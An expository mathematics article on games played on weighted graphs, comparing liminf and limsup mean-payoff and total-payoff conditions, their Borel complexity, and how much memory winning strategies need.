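# Liminf and limsup conditions for mean payoff and total payoff: when they differ and how much memory good strategies need

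## Games on weighted graphs, payoffs and strategies

A game on a graph is a mathematical model of an interaction that never ends. Two players move a token along the edges of a directed graph. Every edge carries a number, and the infinite sequence of numbers along the token's path determines the outcome. Computer scientists use such games to model a program that must meet its specification whatever its environment does. Researchers in operations research, finance and machine learning use a version in which random events replace the opponent.

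The *mean payoff* of a path is the running average of its weights, and its *total payoff* is their running sum. Either sequence can oscillate forever, so a winning condition must use its lower limit (liminf) or its upper limit (limsup). The choice makes no difference in many games, but in others it changes who wins or whether a player can win without memory.

Lloyd Shapley introduced games with random transitions in 1953, and Dean Gillette studied them with the long-run average as payoff in 1957. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski studied the same payoff in games without chance in 1979. Ohlmann (2023) credits them with the first proof that players need no memory in such games on finite graphs (*Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*).

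### Arenas, players and chance

The graph is the *arena* and its vertices are *states*. Each edge carries a real number, its *reward*, and each state has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move on. Every state belongs to Player 1, to Player 2 or to chance. The players pick the next edge in their own states, and in a chance state it is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. The resulting infinite path is a *play*. Player 1 wants high rewards and Player 2 wants low ones.

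In an arena with two states, a and b, Player 1 controls a and can either keep the token there for reward 0 or move it to b for reward 2. Two edges lead from b back to a, with rewards −3 and 0. If Player 2 controls b, Player 2 can choose −3 on every visit. A round trip then gives a total reward of −1 over two steps, so Player 1 does better to stay in a. If b is instead a chance state that picks each edge with probability 1/2, a round trip gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on average, or 0.25 per step, so Player 1 should keep moving.

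If b belongs to Player 2, this is a *deterministic game*, which has two players and no chance. If b is a chance state, it is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which a single player, the *controller*, faces only random events. An arena with both opponent and chance states gives a *turn-based stochastic game*. In a *concurrent* stochastic game, such as rock-paper-scissors repeated forever, both players choose an action at the same time, and the pair of actions determines the next edge or a probability distribution over next edges.

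An arena may have infinitely many states. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, mention stacks, counters and queues as structures that need infinite graphs, since a program with an unbounded counter has a different configuration for each value of the counter. They work with *countable* MDPs, whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An arena is *finitely branching* if every state has only finitely many successors. An infinite arena can still be finitely branching, and this property strongly affects how much memory a player needs.

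### Three payoff sequences and their limits

Write r₁, r₂, r₃, … for the rewards of a play in order. The *point payoff* (PP) is this sequence itself. The *total payoff* (TP) after n steps is r₁ + … + rₙ, and the *mean payoff* (MP) after n steps is that sum divided by n. For a play that repeats the rewards 3, −1, −2 forever, the sequences begin like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | liminf | limsup |
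|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 3 | −1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| TP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| MP | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 2/5 | 0 | 3/7 | 0 | 0 |

The *liminf*, or lower limit, of a sequence is the highest level it eventually stays above, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. The *limsup*, or upper limit, is the highest level it keeps returning to, within the same margin. The running sum in the table returns to both 0 and 3 infinitely often, so its liminf is 0 and its limsup is 3. The running average converges to 0, so both its limits are 0. Either limit can be +∞ or −∞.

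A *liminf condition* such as liminf TP ≥ 0 puts a requirement on the lower limit, and a *limsup condition* puts one on the upper limit. Spelled out, liminf ≥ 0 means that for every margin δ > 0 all terms from some step onward lie above −δ, whereas limsup ≥ 0 needs only infinitely many terms above −δ. The threshold can be *non-strict* (≥ 0) or *strict* (> 0). A play with reward 1 on its first edge and 0 ever after has running average 1/n, which is positive at every step. Its limit is nevertheless 0, so it satisfies liminf MP ≥ 0 and fails liminf MP > 0. (The number 0 itself is a convenience. For a mean-payoff threshold c, subtract c from every reward; for a total-payoff threshold c, add an initial edge with reward −c.)

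Two older conditions use no numbers. A *Büchi condition* requires a play to visit a given set of states infinitely often, and a *co-Büchi condition* requires it to visit a given set only finitely often. With integer rewards, both can be expressed as point-payoff conditions. Liminf PP ≥ 0 holds exactly when negative rewards occur only finitely often, which is co-Büchi, and limsup PP ≥ 0 holds exactly when nonnegative rewards occur infinitely often, which is Büchi. These equivalences can fail with fractional rewards. As Mayr and Munday point out, the rewards −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, … satisfy liminf PP ≥ 0 although all are negative.

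### Prefix-independence

A condition is *prefix-independent* (Mayr and Munday write "shift invariant") if adding, changing or removing a finite beginning of a play never changes who wins. Büchi and co-Büchi conditions have this property, and so do all conditions on point payoff and mean payoff. For mean payoff, this is because a finite beginning adds a fixed amount to the sum, and that amount divided by n tends to 0.

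Total payoff with a finite threshold is not prefix-independent. A play with rewards −5, 0, 0, 0, … fails liminf TP ≥ 0, but the same play without its first edge satisfies it. With a threshold of +∞ or −∞, total payoff is prefix-independent, as Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024) note in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*. A finite prefix shifts all later sums by a fixed amount, which does not affect whether they grow without bound or stay above some level.

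Total payoff depends on the rewards already collected, so the right choice in a state can depend on the past. Suppose a controller reaches a state with a reward sum of either −1 or −5, depending on an earlier chance event, and the condition is liminf TP ≥ 0. The state has two exits. The safe exit gives a reward of 1, and the risky exit gives 10 or −10 with probability 1/2 each. All rewards after either exit are 0. If the sum is −1, the controller should take the safe exit, which wins for certain. If the sum is −5, the safe exit loses for certain, so the controller should take the risky exit, which wins with probability 1/2.

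Prefix-independence also allows a player to merge strategies, as Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) show for deterministic games in their textbook *Games on Graphs*. Suppose Player 1 has, for each winning start state, a winning strategy that looks only at the current state. Player 1 numbers these strategies and, in each state, follows the lowest-numbered one that wins from that state. The number never increases during the play, so from some point on the play follows a single winning strategy. Because the objective is prefix-independent, the moves before that point don't affect the outcome, and the merged strategy wins from every winning state.

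### Winning for sure, winning probably, and a high average

When a game involves chance, a player can pursue different aims with the same payoff. A strategy wins *surely* if every play that can arise satisfies the condition, and *almost surely* if the condition holds with probability 1. In the two-state MDP above, suppose the condition is liminf MP > 0 and the controller always moves to b. By the law of large numbers, the running average tends to 0.25 with probability 1, so this strategy wins almost surely. It does not win surely, because the random draw could be −3 on every visit.

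Where certainty is out of reach, the controller can maximise the probability that a threshold condition holds. Or the controller can score each play by its liminf (or limsup) and maximise the expected score. These are different problems, as two lotteries show:

- Lottery A leads with probability 0.9 to a loop with reward 1 and with probability 0.1 to a loop with reward −100.
- Lottery B leads with probability 0.5 to a loop with reward 10 and with probability 0.5 to a loop with reward −1.

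For the condition liminf MP ≥ 0, lottery A succeeds with probability 0.9 and lottery B with probability 0.5. The expected liminf MP is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 for A and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 for B. A is therefore the better choice for meeting the threshold, and B for maximizing the expected value. The limits exist in every loop, so this conflict does not come from the difference between liminf and limsup. Mayr and Munday make the same distinction between their own results, which concern threshold probabilities, and William Sudderth's work on expected payoffs, where a good strategy may accept a high probability of a negative limit.

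Expected payoff can be defined in two ways. One can take the limit of each play and then average over plays, or average the reward at each step and then take the limit. Suppose a coin toss chooses between a fixed reward sequence and the same sequence with all signs reversed. The sequence consists of alternating blocks of +1 and −1, with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In both cases the running average swings forever between values close to −1/3 and 1/3, so the expected liminf is −1/3. The expected reward at every step is 0, so the second definition gives 0. Bertrand and colleagues prove that for mean payoff in finite MDPs the best achievable value is the same under both definitions, and they warn that this does not automatically carry over to MDPs with infinitely many states.

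### Values, and why the best strategy may not exist

The *value* of a state in an MDP is the supremum, over all strategies, of the probability that the condition holds (or of the expected payoff). In a game with an opponent, it is the supremum over Player 1's strategies of the infimum of that quantity over Player 2's strategies. In turn-based games with the threshold conditions above, Player 2 also has, for every ε > 0, a strategy that keeps Player 1 from getting more than the value plus ε. This follows from determinacy theorems of Donald Martin for games without chance and of Ashok Maitra and Sudderth for games with chance.

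A strategy is *ε-optimal* if it comes within ε of the value, *optimal* if it attains the value, and *almost-sure* if it wins with probability 1. When the value is finite, ε-optimal strategies exist for every ε > 0 by the definition of the supremum, but optimal strategies may not exist.

A ladder of states s₁, s₂, s₃, … shows what can go wrong. In sₙ the controller can climb to sₙ₊₁, with reward −1, or stop. After a stop in sₙ, chance leads with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ to a loop with reward 0 and otherwise to a loop with reward −1. The condition is liminf MP ≥ 0. Higher stops are safer, so the value of s₁ is 1, and a controller who wants to come within ε stops at some n with 2⁻ⁿ ≤ ε. But every stop carries some risk, and a controller who climbs forever loses outright. Randomising over when to stop only averages numbers below 1. The value is therefore 1 and no strategy wins almost surely. The ladder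 has only two choices per state, so infinite branching is not to blame; it is the endless supply of new states that always leaves a better option higher up. (Simultaneous moves can produce the same failure even on a finite arena.)

### Strategies and their memory

In full generality a *strategy* assigns to every finite beginning of a play the next choice. It is *deterministic* if that choice is a single edge, and *randomised* if it is a probability distribution over edges. Such a rule may use the entire past, which makes it an infinite object, so most of the theory asks how much of the past a player can afford to throw away. A memory consists of a set of memory states, an initial one, and a rule that updates the memory state after each edge. The strategy then chooses on the basis of the current state of the arena and the current memory state. The standard classes are these:

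- A *memoryless* (or *positional*) strategy has one memory state, so its choice depends only on the current state of the arena.
- A *finite-memory* strategy has a fixed finite number of memory states. One bit means two of them.
- A *step counter* holds the number of steps taken so far. Strategies with a step counter and nothing else also go by the name of *Markov strategies*.
- A *reward counter* holds the sum of the rewards so far.

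A strategy can also combine types of memory, for instance a step counter and one bit. Both counters are unbounded, but each records only one aspect of the past, and the player cannot choose what it stores.

Bertrand and colleagues give a game in which memory is necessary. It has a single state with two loops, and Player 1 must use both infinitely often. A deterministic memoryless strategy takes the same loop forever and loses. One bit of memory is enough to win, because Player 1 can record which loop came last and take the other. A step counter also works, with Player 1 taking one loop at even steps and the other at odd steps. A memoryless strategy that tosses a coin on each visit wins almost surely, though not surely.

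These resources are not interchangeable, and a step counter, although infinite, cannot always replace one bit. Suppose Player 2 goes left or right, both routes reach the same state after one step, and Player 1 wins by naming the side that Player 2 took. Player 1 can win this game with one bit of memory, but not with only a step counter, which reads 1 in either case.

Suppose that from a state s the controller can repeatedly choose any number n and make a detour through a state xₙ, with reward −1/n on the way out and 0 on the way back. To satisfy liminf PP ≥ 0, the controller must choose values of n that tend to infinity. A strategy with a step counter can do this, but a deterministic strategy with finite memory chooses among only finitely many detours, so it receives some fixed negative reward infinitely often.

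In the "match the number" game of Bose and colleagues, a reward counter is enough for Player 1 to win, but a step counter with finite memory is not. Player 2 picks an edge with reward −i, for any i, and Player 1 answers with an edge of reward +j, aiming for a sum above 0. Player 1 only needs to know the sum so far. With a step counter and finite memory, Player 1 has only finitely many possible answers, because the answer always comes after exactly one step, so Player 2 can pick a number larger than all of them.

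Randomised strategies include the deterministic ones with the same memory, but randomisation and memory also cannot be ranked in a single order, because neither can always replace the other. In the left-or-right game, a player who tosses a coin instead of using one bit of memory wins only half the time. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows a deterministic player's strategy can beat it, however much memory it uses.

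An *upper bound* on memory is a claim that every arena of some kind has a good strategy in a given class, for example that a step counter always suffices on finitely branching arenas. A *lower bound* is a claim that in at least one arena, no strategy in a given class is good. A standard way to prove an upper bound is to build a larger arena whose states are pairs of an old state and a memory state, since a memoryless strategy there is the same as a strategy with that memory in the original. Lower bound proofs can also build memory into the arena. Bose and colleagues observe that if all paths from the start to any given state have the same length, the state already determines the step count. A step counter then adds nothing, so it remains only to show that no finite-memory strategy is good.

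A lower bound rules out only the classes of memory for which it is proved. If neither a step counter nor finite memory is enough, a reward counter, an unbounded stack or some other device without a standard name may still be enough. Mayr and Munday stress that there is no weakest kind of infinite memory, so a bound can be tight only relative to a chosen list of classes.

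## How liminf and limsup conditions differ as sets of plays

A winning condition is the set of plays that Player 1 wins. Replacing liminf with limsup can only enlarge this set, because the liminf of a sequence never exceeds its limsup. A few reward sequences show how large the difference can be.

### Sequences with different limits

Start with one 1, follow it with two 0s, then four 1s, eight 0s and so on, doubling the length of the block each time. At the ends of the blocks, the sums and averages are:

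| Step | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| Average | 1 | 1/3 | 5/7 | 1/3 | 21/31 | 1/3 |

After a block of 0s the average is exactly 1/3, and after a block of 1s that ends at step n it is 2/3 + 1/(3n). So liminf MP is 1/3 and limsup MP is 2/3. If Player 1 needs an average of at least 1/2, Player 1 wins this play under the limsup condition and loses it under the liminf condition.

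The blocks have to grow because a reward r at step n + 1 changes the average by (r − MPₙ)/(n + 1), where MPₙ is the average after n steps, and with bounded rewards this change tends to 0. Lowering the average from 2/3 to 1/3 takes as many 0s as there have been steps so far. If the play instead alternates between ten 1s and ten 0s, the average converges to 1/2. The average also converges whenever a single player on a finite graph uses a deterministic strategy with finite memory, since the play then ends in a repeating cycle.

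With unbounded rewards, the average can swing much further. Mayr and Munday use the reward (−1)ⁿ2ⁿ at step n. The rewards −2, 4, −8, 16, −32, 64 give the sums −2, 2, −6, 10, −22, 42 and the averages −2, 1, −2, 2.5, −4.4, 7. Each reward outweighs all earlier ones combined, so liminf MP is −∞ and limsup MP is +∞. Their graph is a single infinite path with no choices, and Player 1 wins on it for every finite limsup threshold but loses for every finite liminf threshold.

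Mean and total payoff can also differ when the average converges. Let the reward be −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. After a million steps the sum is −20 and the average is −0.00002. The mean payoff converges to 0 while the total payoff tends to −∞. With +1 in place of −1, the total payoff tends to +∞ and the mean payoff is still 0.

### Twelve conditions and the implications between them

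Mean payoff gives four conditions, since the limit can be a liminf or a limsup and the threshold 0 can be strict or non-strict. Total payoff with threshold 0 gives another four. Infinite thresholds add the last four, which require the liminf or limsup of the total payoff to equal +∞ or to exceed −∞. The table orders all twelve from strongest to weakest. The last column gives a play that satisfies both conditions in its row and neither condition in the row above.

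| Liminf condition | Limsup condition | Separating play |
|---|---|---|
| liminf MP > 0 | limsup MP > 0 | |
| liminf TP = +∞ | limsup TP = +∞ | 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise 0 |
| liminf TP > 0 | limsup TP > 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, … |
| liminf TP ≥ 0 | limsup TP ≥ 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
| liminf TP > −∞ | limsup TP > −∞ | −1, 0, 0, 0, … |
| liminf MP ≥ 0 | limsup MP ≥ 0 | −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise 0 |

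Each condition implies all those below it in its column, and each liminf condition implies the limsup condition beside it. Most of this is immediate, but the steps between mean and total payoff need an argument:

- If liminf MP > 0, there is a c > 0 such that the average is at least c from some step on. The sum after n steps is then at least cn, so it tends to +∞. If only limsup MP > 0 holds, the sum is at least cn infinitely often, which gives limsup TP = +∞.
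- If liminf TP > −∞, there is an m such that the sum is at least −m from some step on. The average is then at least −m/n, which tends to 0, so liminf MP ≥ 0. For limsup, replace "from some step on" by "infinitely often". Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, use the same argument to get from a finite total-payoff threshold to mean payoff at least 0.

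No other implications hold. In each play in the last column, the sum and the average have a limit (possibly infinite), so the play is a counterexample to the upward implication for both liminf and limsup. The earlier play with doubling blocks of +1 and −1, whose averages swing between −1/3 and 1/3, satisfies limsup MP > 0, the strongest condition on the right, and violates liminf MP ≥ 0, the weakest on the left. So no condition on the right implies one on the left.

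Two conditions that differ on some plays may still have the same winner in a given game. Suppose Player 1 controls a single state with one loop of reward +1 and one of reward −1. Player 1 could produce the oscillating play, but taking the +1 loop forever satisfies all twelve conditions. The choice between liminf and limsup affects the winner only where Player 1 cannot win without oscillating plays, or where Player 2 or chance can force them.

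### Negated rewards and the opponent's condition

Multiplying every reward by −1 negates every average, so the limsup MP of the new rewards is −liminf MP of the old ones. The same holds for total and point payoff. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) gives this identity for the point payoff of each play, and a version for stochastic games in which Player 1's value for the limsup of the rewards and Player 2's value for the liminf of the negated rewards add up to 0.

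The identity turns Player 2's aim into one of the twelve conditions. If Player 1 needs liminf MP ≥ 0, then Player 2 wins exactly when liminf MP < 0. With negated rewards, this becomes limsup MP > 0, so Player 2 must push the average of the negated rewards above some fixed positive level infinitely often. If Player 1 needs limsup MP ≥ 0, then Player 2 wins when limsup MP < 0, which becomes liminf MP > 0. Player 2 must then keep that average above a positive level from some step on, which is much more demanding.

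Total payoff follows the same rule. If a player's condition is liminf TP ≥ 0, the opponent's is limsup TP > 0, and if it is limsup TP ≥ 0, the opponent's is liminf TP > 0. The opponent's condition is limsup TP > −∞ against liminf TP = +∞, and liminf TP > −∞ against limsup TP = +∞. Turning the table of twelve conditions upside down moves each condition to the cell of the opponent's condition.

The twelve conditions therefore describe only six games, each from both players' sides. A theorem about the memory Player 1 needs for limsup MP > 0 is also a theorem about the memory Player 2 needs against liminf MP ≥ 0. This holds for any class of arenas closed under swapping the players' states and negating all rewards, such as finitely branching arenas.

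In *Positionality in Σ⁰₂ and a completeness result*, Ohlmann and Skrzypczak (2023) show that liminf MP > 0 is the only one of the four mean-payoff conditions that never requires memory to win on infinite graphs. (They write it as limsup < 0 because their protagonist wants low weights.) In a limsup MP ≥ 0 game, Player 2 therefore never needs memory, while Player 1 sometimes does. In a liminf MP ≥ 0 game, either player may need memory.

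An MDP has no opponent, so duality does not reduce the limsup problem to the liminf problem. Maximising the probability of limsup MP > 0 is equivalent to minimising the probability of liminf MP ≥ 0 with all rewards negated, which is a different problem from maximising that probability.

### Open sets, closed sets and the Borel hierarchy

The conditions also differ in how the outcome depends on finite parts of a play. A condition is *open* if every play that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees the condition, whatever happens afterwards. "The sum is at least 0 at some step after the hundredth" is open. A condition is *closed* if its complement is open, which means that every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. "The sum never drops below −5" is closed. A condition that depends only on the first hundred rewards is both open and closed.

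None of the prefix-independent conditions above is open or closed. If some finite beginning guaranteed a win, every play would win, because adding that beginning does not change the winner. The same reasoning applies to a beginning that guarantees a loss. To describe such conditions one has to combine infinitely many open or closed ones, and the *Borel hierarchy* classifies sets by how many rounds of combination they need:

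- Level one consists of the open sets, written Σ⁰₁, and the closed sets, written Π⁰₁.
- Level two consists of the countable unions of closed sets (Σ⁰₂) and the countable intersections of open sets (Π⁰₂).
- Level three consists of the countable unions of Π⁰₂ sets (Σ⁰₃) and the countable intersections of Σ⁰₂ sets (Π⁰₃).

Taking the complement swaps Σ and Π and keeps the level the same. The co-Büchi condition is Σ⁰₂ because it is the union over all i of the closed conditions "no visit after step i". The Büchi condition is Π⁰₂ because it is the intersection over all i of the open conditions "some visit after step i".

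The condition liminf MP ≥ 0 holds when, for every m, the average payoff stays at or above −1/m from some step i on. For fixed m and i, the set of plays that satisfy this bound is closed, because any violation occurs at a finite step. Taking the union over i gives a Σ⁰₂ set for each m, and intersecting these sets over all m gives a Π⁰₃ set. The strict condition liminf MP > 0 holds when, for some m, the average stays at or above 1/m from some step on. The plays that satisfy it form a countable union of closed sets, over m and i, so this condition is only Σ⁰₂. The strict condition is therefore simpler than the non-strict one for liminf, while the reverse holds for limsup.

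In the table below, "∃" stands for a union and "∀" for an intersection over positive integers. MPⱼ and TPⱼ are the average and the sum after j steps. Bose and colleagues give the formulas for the second level, and the other formulas follow the same pattern. Opponents' conditions are in neighbouring rows.

| Condition | Built from finite prefixes | Rational rewards | Integer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
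| liminf MP > 0 | ∃m ∃i ∀j≥i: MPⱼ ≥ 1/m | Σ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₂ |
| limsup MP ≥ 0 | ∀m ∀i ∃j≥i: MPⱼ ≥ −1/m | Π⁰₂ | Π⁰₂ |
| liminf MP ≥ 0 | ∀m ∃i ∀j≥i: MPⱼ ≥ −1/m | Π⁰₃ | Π⁰₃ |
| limsup MP > 0 | ∃m ∀i ∃j≥i: MPⱼ ≥ 1/m | Σ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₃ |
| liminf TP > −∞ | ∃m ∃i ∀j≥i: TPⱼ ≥ −m | Σ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₂ |
| limsup TP = +∞ | ∀m ∀i ∃j≥i: TPⱼ ≥ m | Π⁰₂ | Π⁰₂ |
| liminf TP = +∞ | ∀m ∃i ∀j≥i: TPⱼ ≥ m | Π⁰₃ | Π⁰₃ |
| limsup TP > −∞ | ∃m ∀i ∃j≥i: TPⱼ ≥ −m | Σ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₃ |
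| liminf TP > 0 | ∃m ∃i ∀j≥i: TPⱼ ≥ 1/m | Σ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₂ |
| limsup TP ≥ 0 | ∀m ∀i ∃j≥i: TPⱼ ≥ −1/m | Π⁰₂ | Π⁰₂ |
| liminf TP ≥ 0 | ∀m ∃i ∀j≥i: TPⱼ ≥ −1/m | Π⁰₃ | Σ⁰₂ |
| limsup TP > 0 | ∃m ∀i ∃j≥i: TPⱼ ≥ 1/m | Σ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂ |

A formula gives only an upper bound on a condition's level, since a simpler formula might define the same condition. To rule this out, one codes a set of known level into the condition. A standard choice is the set of sequences c₀, c₁, c₂, … of natural numbers in which every number occurs only finitely often, which is Π⁰₃ and not Σ⁰₃. Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove (2024), in *A positional Π⁰₃-complete objective*, turn a sequence into the rewards c₁ − c₀, c₂ − c₁, c₃ − c₂, …. After k steps the sum is cₖ − c₀, which tends to +∞ exactly when every number occurs finitely often. If liminf TP = +∞ were Σ⁰₃, the original set would therefore be Σ⁰₃ too, which is false.

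A similar coding works for liminf MP ≥ 0, even with rewards of only −1 and +1. For each number c of the sequence, in order, the play takes −1 until the average is at most −1/(c + 2), then +1 until the sum is back at 0. If some c occurs infinitely often, the average falls to −1/(c + 2) or lower infinitely often, so liminf MP is negative. If every number occurs only finitely often, the lowest average reached for each number tends to 0, so liminf MP is 0.

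Running averages show the same pattern outside game theory. *Borel complexity of sets of points with prescribed Birkhoff averages* (Deka, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many dynamical systems, the points where the average of a quantity along the orbit converges to a given number form a set exactly at the third level of the Borel hierarchy. *Some complexity results in the theory of normal numbers* (Airey, Jackson and Mance, 2016) considers how often the best finite rule mispredicts a digit of a number from the digits after it. The set of numbers for which the lower limit of this error rate is at least s is exactly Π⁰₃, while the corresponding set for the upper limit is exactly Π⁰₂. Liminf MP ≥ 0 and limsup MP ≥ 0 differ in the same way.

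### Integer and fractional rewards

Only the last two rows of the table of levels change when the rewards are integers. An integer sum greater than −1 is at least 0, so the margins 1/m are unnecessary. Liminf TP ≥ 0 then holds exactly when the sum is at least 0 from some step on, so the set of plays satisfying it is a countable union of closed sets. Likewise, limsup TP > 0 is equivalent to limsup TP ≥ 1.

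When rewards can be fractions, their sums can approach a limit without reaching it. The rewards −1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, … have the sums −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, −1/5, …, so liminf TP is 0 although every sum is negative. Chatterjee and colleagues point to the same contrast between integer sums, which reach a finite limit, and averages, which may only approach it. Averages of integer rewards can already be fractions, so allowing fractional rewards doesn't change the mean-payoff rows.

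Rational rewards differ from integer rewards here only when their denominators are unbounded. If all rewards are multiples of 1/100, for example, multiplying them by 100 gives integers. With arbitrary rational rewards, one can code each natural number c as the pair of rewards −1/(c + 1) and 1/(c + 1). The sum then returns to 0 after each pair, and liminf TP is 0 exactly when every number occurs only finitely often. So liminf TP ≥ 0 is exactly at the third level, and by duality so is limsup TP > 0. This affects theorems about memory. Bose and colleagues can transfer their result for limsup TP ≥ 0 to limsup TP > 0 when the denominators are bounded, but not for rational rewards in general.

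Point payoff behaves in the same way. Liminf PP ≥ 0 is Σ⁰₂ for integer rewards, where it is a co-Büchi condition, and Π⁰₃ for rational ones. When chance is involved, a condition one level higher may need no more memory. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) compares limsup PP > 0 with limsup PP ≥ 0 for real rewards. The plays with limsup PP > 0 are the union, over all k, of those with limsup PP ≥ 2⁻ᵏ. For large enough k, the plays with limsup PP ≥ 2⁻ᵏ account for all but ε of the union's probability, so ε-optimal strategies need the same memory for both thresholds. The paper leaves the strict case open for optimal strategies.

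### Why the level matters for memory

Every condition in the table lies within the first three levels, so in a game without chance one of the players always has a winning strategy. Philip Wolfe proved this for the second level in 1955 and Morton Davis for the third in 1964, before Martin's theorem covered all Borel sets in 1975. The level also limits which methods a player can use to win.

Open conditions are the easiest to handle. Bose and colleagues show that on a finitely branching arena, a winning strategy for an open condition secures the win within some fixed number of steps, whatever Player 2 does. If there were no such bound, there would be arbitrarily long histories in which Player 1 follows the strategy and the win is not yet certain. These histories form an infinite, finitely branching tree, which must have an infinite branch. This branch is a play of the winning strategy on which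 the win never becomes certain, which contradicts openness. The argument fails with infinite branching, since Player 2 could begin by choosing how long the game takes.

A Π⁰₂ condition such as limsup MP ≥ 0 requires Player 1 to meet infinitely many open goals of the form "at some step after m, the average is at least −1/m". Player 1 can meet them one after another, each within a known number of steps, so the step count determines which goal is current. This doesn't work for liminf MP ≥ 0, whose goals have the form "from some step on, the average stays at or above −1/m", because no finite part of a play completes such a goal. Player 1 has to work towards the next goal while protecting all the earlier ones.

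A condition's level in the Borel hierarchy does not determine how much memory a player needs. Liminf MP > 0 and liminf TP > 0 are both Σ⁰₂, but the first needs no memory on any graph, while for the second even a step counter with finite memory may not be enough on finitely branching arenas. Similarly, liminf TP = +∞ and liminf MP ≥ 0 are both exactly Π⁰₃. The second needs memory, but Casares and colleagues prove that the first needs none on any graph when the rewards are integers.

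Even a condition and its complement, which always share a level of the Borel hierarchy, can require different amounts of memory. *Infinite lexicographic products of positional objectives* (Casares, Ohlmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that a player who wants some number to occur infinitely often never needs memory, and that this condition is exactly Σ⁰₃. The opponent wants every number to occur only finitely often. In a single state with one loop for each natural number, the opponent can do this with a step counter but not with a deterministic memoryless strategy.

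## One payoff on a finite graph

With one mean-payoff objective on a finite graph, the best average that Player 1 can guarantee against an opponent is the same for liminf and limsup, because a long path through finitely many states consists almost entirely of cycles. The two limits can still differ on individual plays, since two players who cooperate can make the average oscillate forever.

### A game with value 1/2

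Player 1 controls the states a and c, and Player 2 controls b. From a, Player 1 can move to b for reward 3 or to c for reward 1. From b, Player 2 can move to a for reward −1 or to c for reward −5. The only edge from c leads back to a, with reward 0. The graph has three simple cycles (cycles that visit no state twice before they close):

| Cycle | Rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a → b → a | 3, −1 | 1 |
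| a → c → a | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| a → b → c → a | 3, −5, 0 | −2/3 |

Player 1 can guarantee an average of 1/2 by always moving from a to c. Moving to b earns the reward 3 and would give an average of 1 if Player 2 returned directly to a, but Player 2 goes through c instead, and that cycle averages −2/3. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 1/2 by always moving from b to c, because this removes the cycle with average 1 and the best remaining cycle averages 1/2. The value is therefore 1/2 from all three states.

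A play that starts in b can begin badly for Player 1. If Player 2 moves to c, the sums are −5, −5, −4, −4, −3, −3 and so on. After n steps the sum is at least n/2 − 6, and the constant 6 does not affect the long-run average.

### The cycle argument

The same reasoning works for any finite graph without chance. Let the graph have N states and rewards between −W and W. Suppose Player 1 has a memoryless strategy σ that secures the value v from a start state s. If we delete only the edges that σ does not choose in Player 1's states, the plays that can arise against σ are exactly the infinite paths from s in the smaller graph.

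1. Every cycle that is reachable from s in the smaller graph has average at least v. Otherwise Player 2 could walk to a cycle with a lower average and go round it forever. The average of that play would converge to a number below v, so σ would not secure v under either limit.
2. Take the first n steps of any path from s. When a state repeats, cut out the cycle that has just closed and join the ends. Continue until no state repeats. The path that remains has some number k of edges, with k ≤ N − 1, and its sum is at least −Wk. The cycles have n − k edges altogether, and their sum is at least v(n − k).
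3. The sum of all n rewards is therefore at least v(n − k) − Wk = vn − (v + W)k. Since v ≤ W, this is at least vn − 2W(N − 1).

Dividing by n shows that the average after n steps is at least v − 2W(N − 1)/n. So liminf MP is at least v on every play against σ, even when Player 2 uses unlimited memory.

Similarly, if Player 2 has a memoryless strategy that holds Player 1 to v, every cycle that Player 1 can reach against it has average at most v. The sum after n steps is then at most vn + 2W(N − 1), so limsup MP is at most v. Player 1 can therefore guarantee that liminf MP is at least v, and Player 2 can guarantee that limsup MP is at most v. Since liminf MP never exceeds limsup MP, both games have value v, and the same memoryless strategies are optimal in both.

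For a threshold of 0, Player 1 therefore wins each of liminf MP ≥ 0 and limsup MP ≥ 0 exactly when v ≥ 0, and each of liminf MP > 0 and limsup MP > 0 exactly when v > 0. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) define the outcome by limsup and remark that using liminf would make essentially no difference.

The constant 2W(N − 1) is usually larger than necessary. In the example it is 20, while the true shortfall is 6. If all states have the same value v, the exact shortfall can be found by assigning each state u a number h(u), called its *bias* or *potential*, such that every edge from u to w in the smaller graph has reward at least v + h(u) − h(w). The intermediate biases cancel along a path, so the sum of the rewards after n steps is at least vn + h(first state) − h(last state). In the example, h(a) = 0, h(c) = −1/2 and h(b) = −6 satisfy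 the condition, so the sum for plays from b is at least n/2 − 6.

The argument needs finitely many states, because a path through an infinite graph may never repeat a state.

### Why the players need no memory

The cycle argument depends on good memoryless strategies existing. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved in 1979 that in every mean-payoff game on a finite graph without chance, each player has a memoryless strategy that is optimal from every start state against all strategies of the opponent.

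A finite version of the game explains part of this. In it, play stops as soon as a state repeats, and the payoff is the average of the cycle that has just closed. This game has finitely many plays, so backward induction gives its value v. Player 1 can turn an optimal strategy for it into one for the infinite game by forgetting each cycle when it closes and continuing as if the play had just reached the repeated state for the first time. Every forgotten cycle has average at least v, so the bound on the sum holds again.

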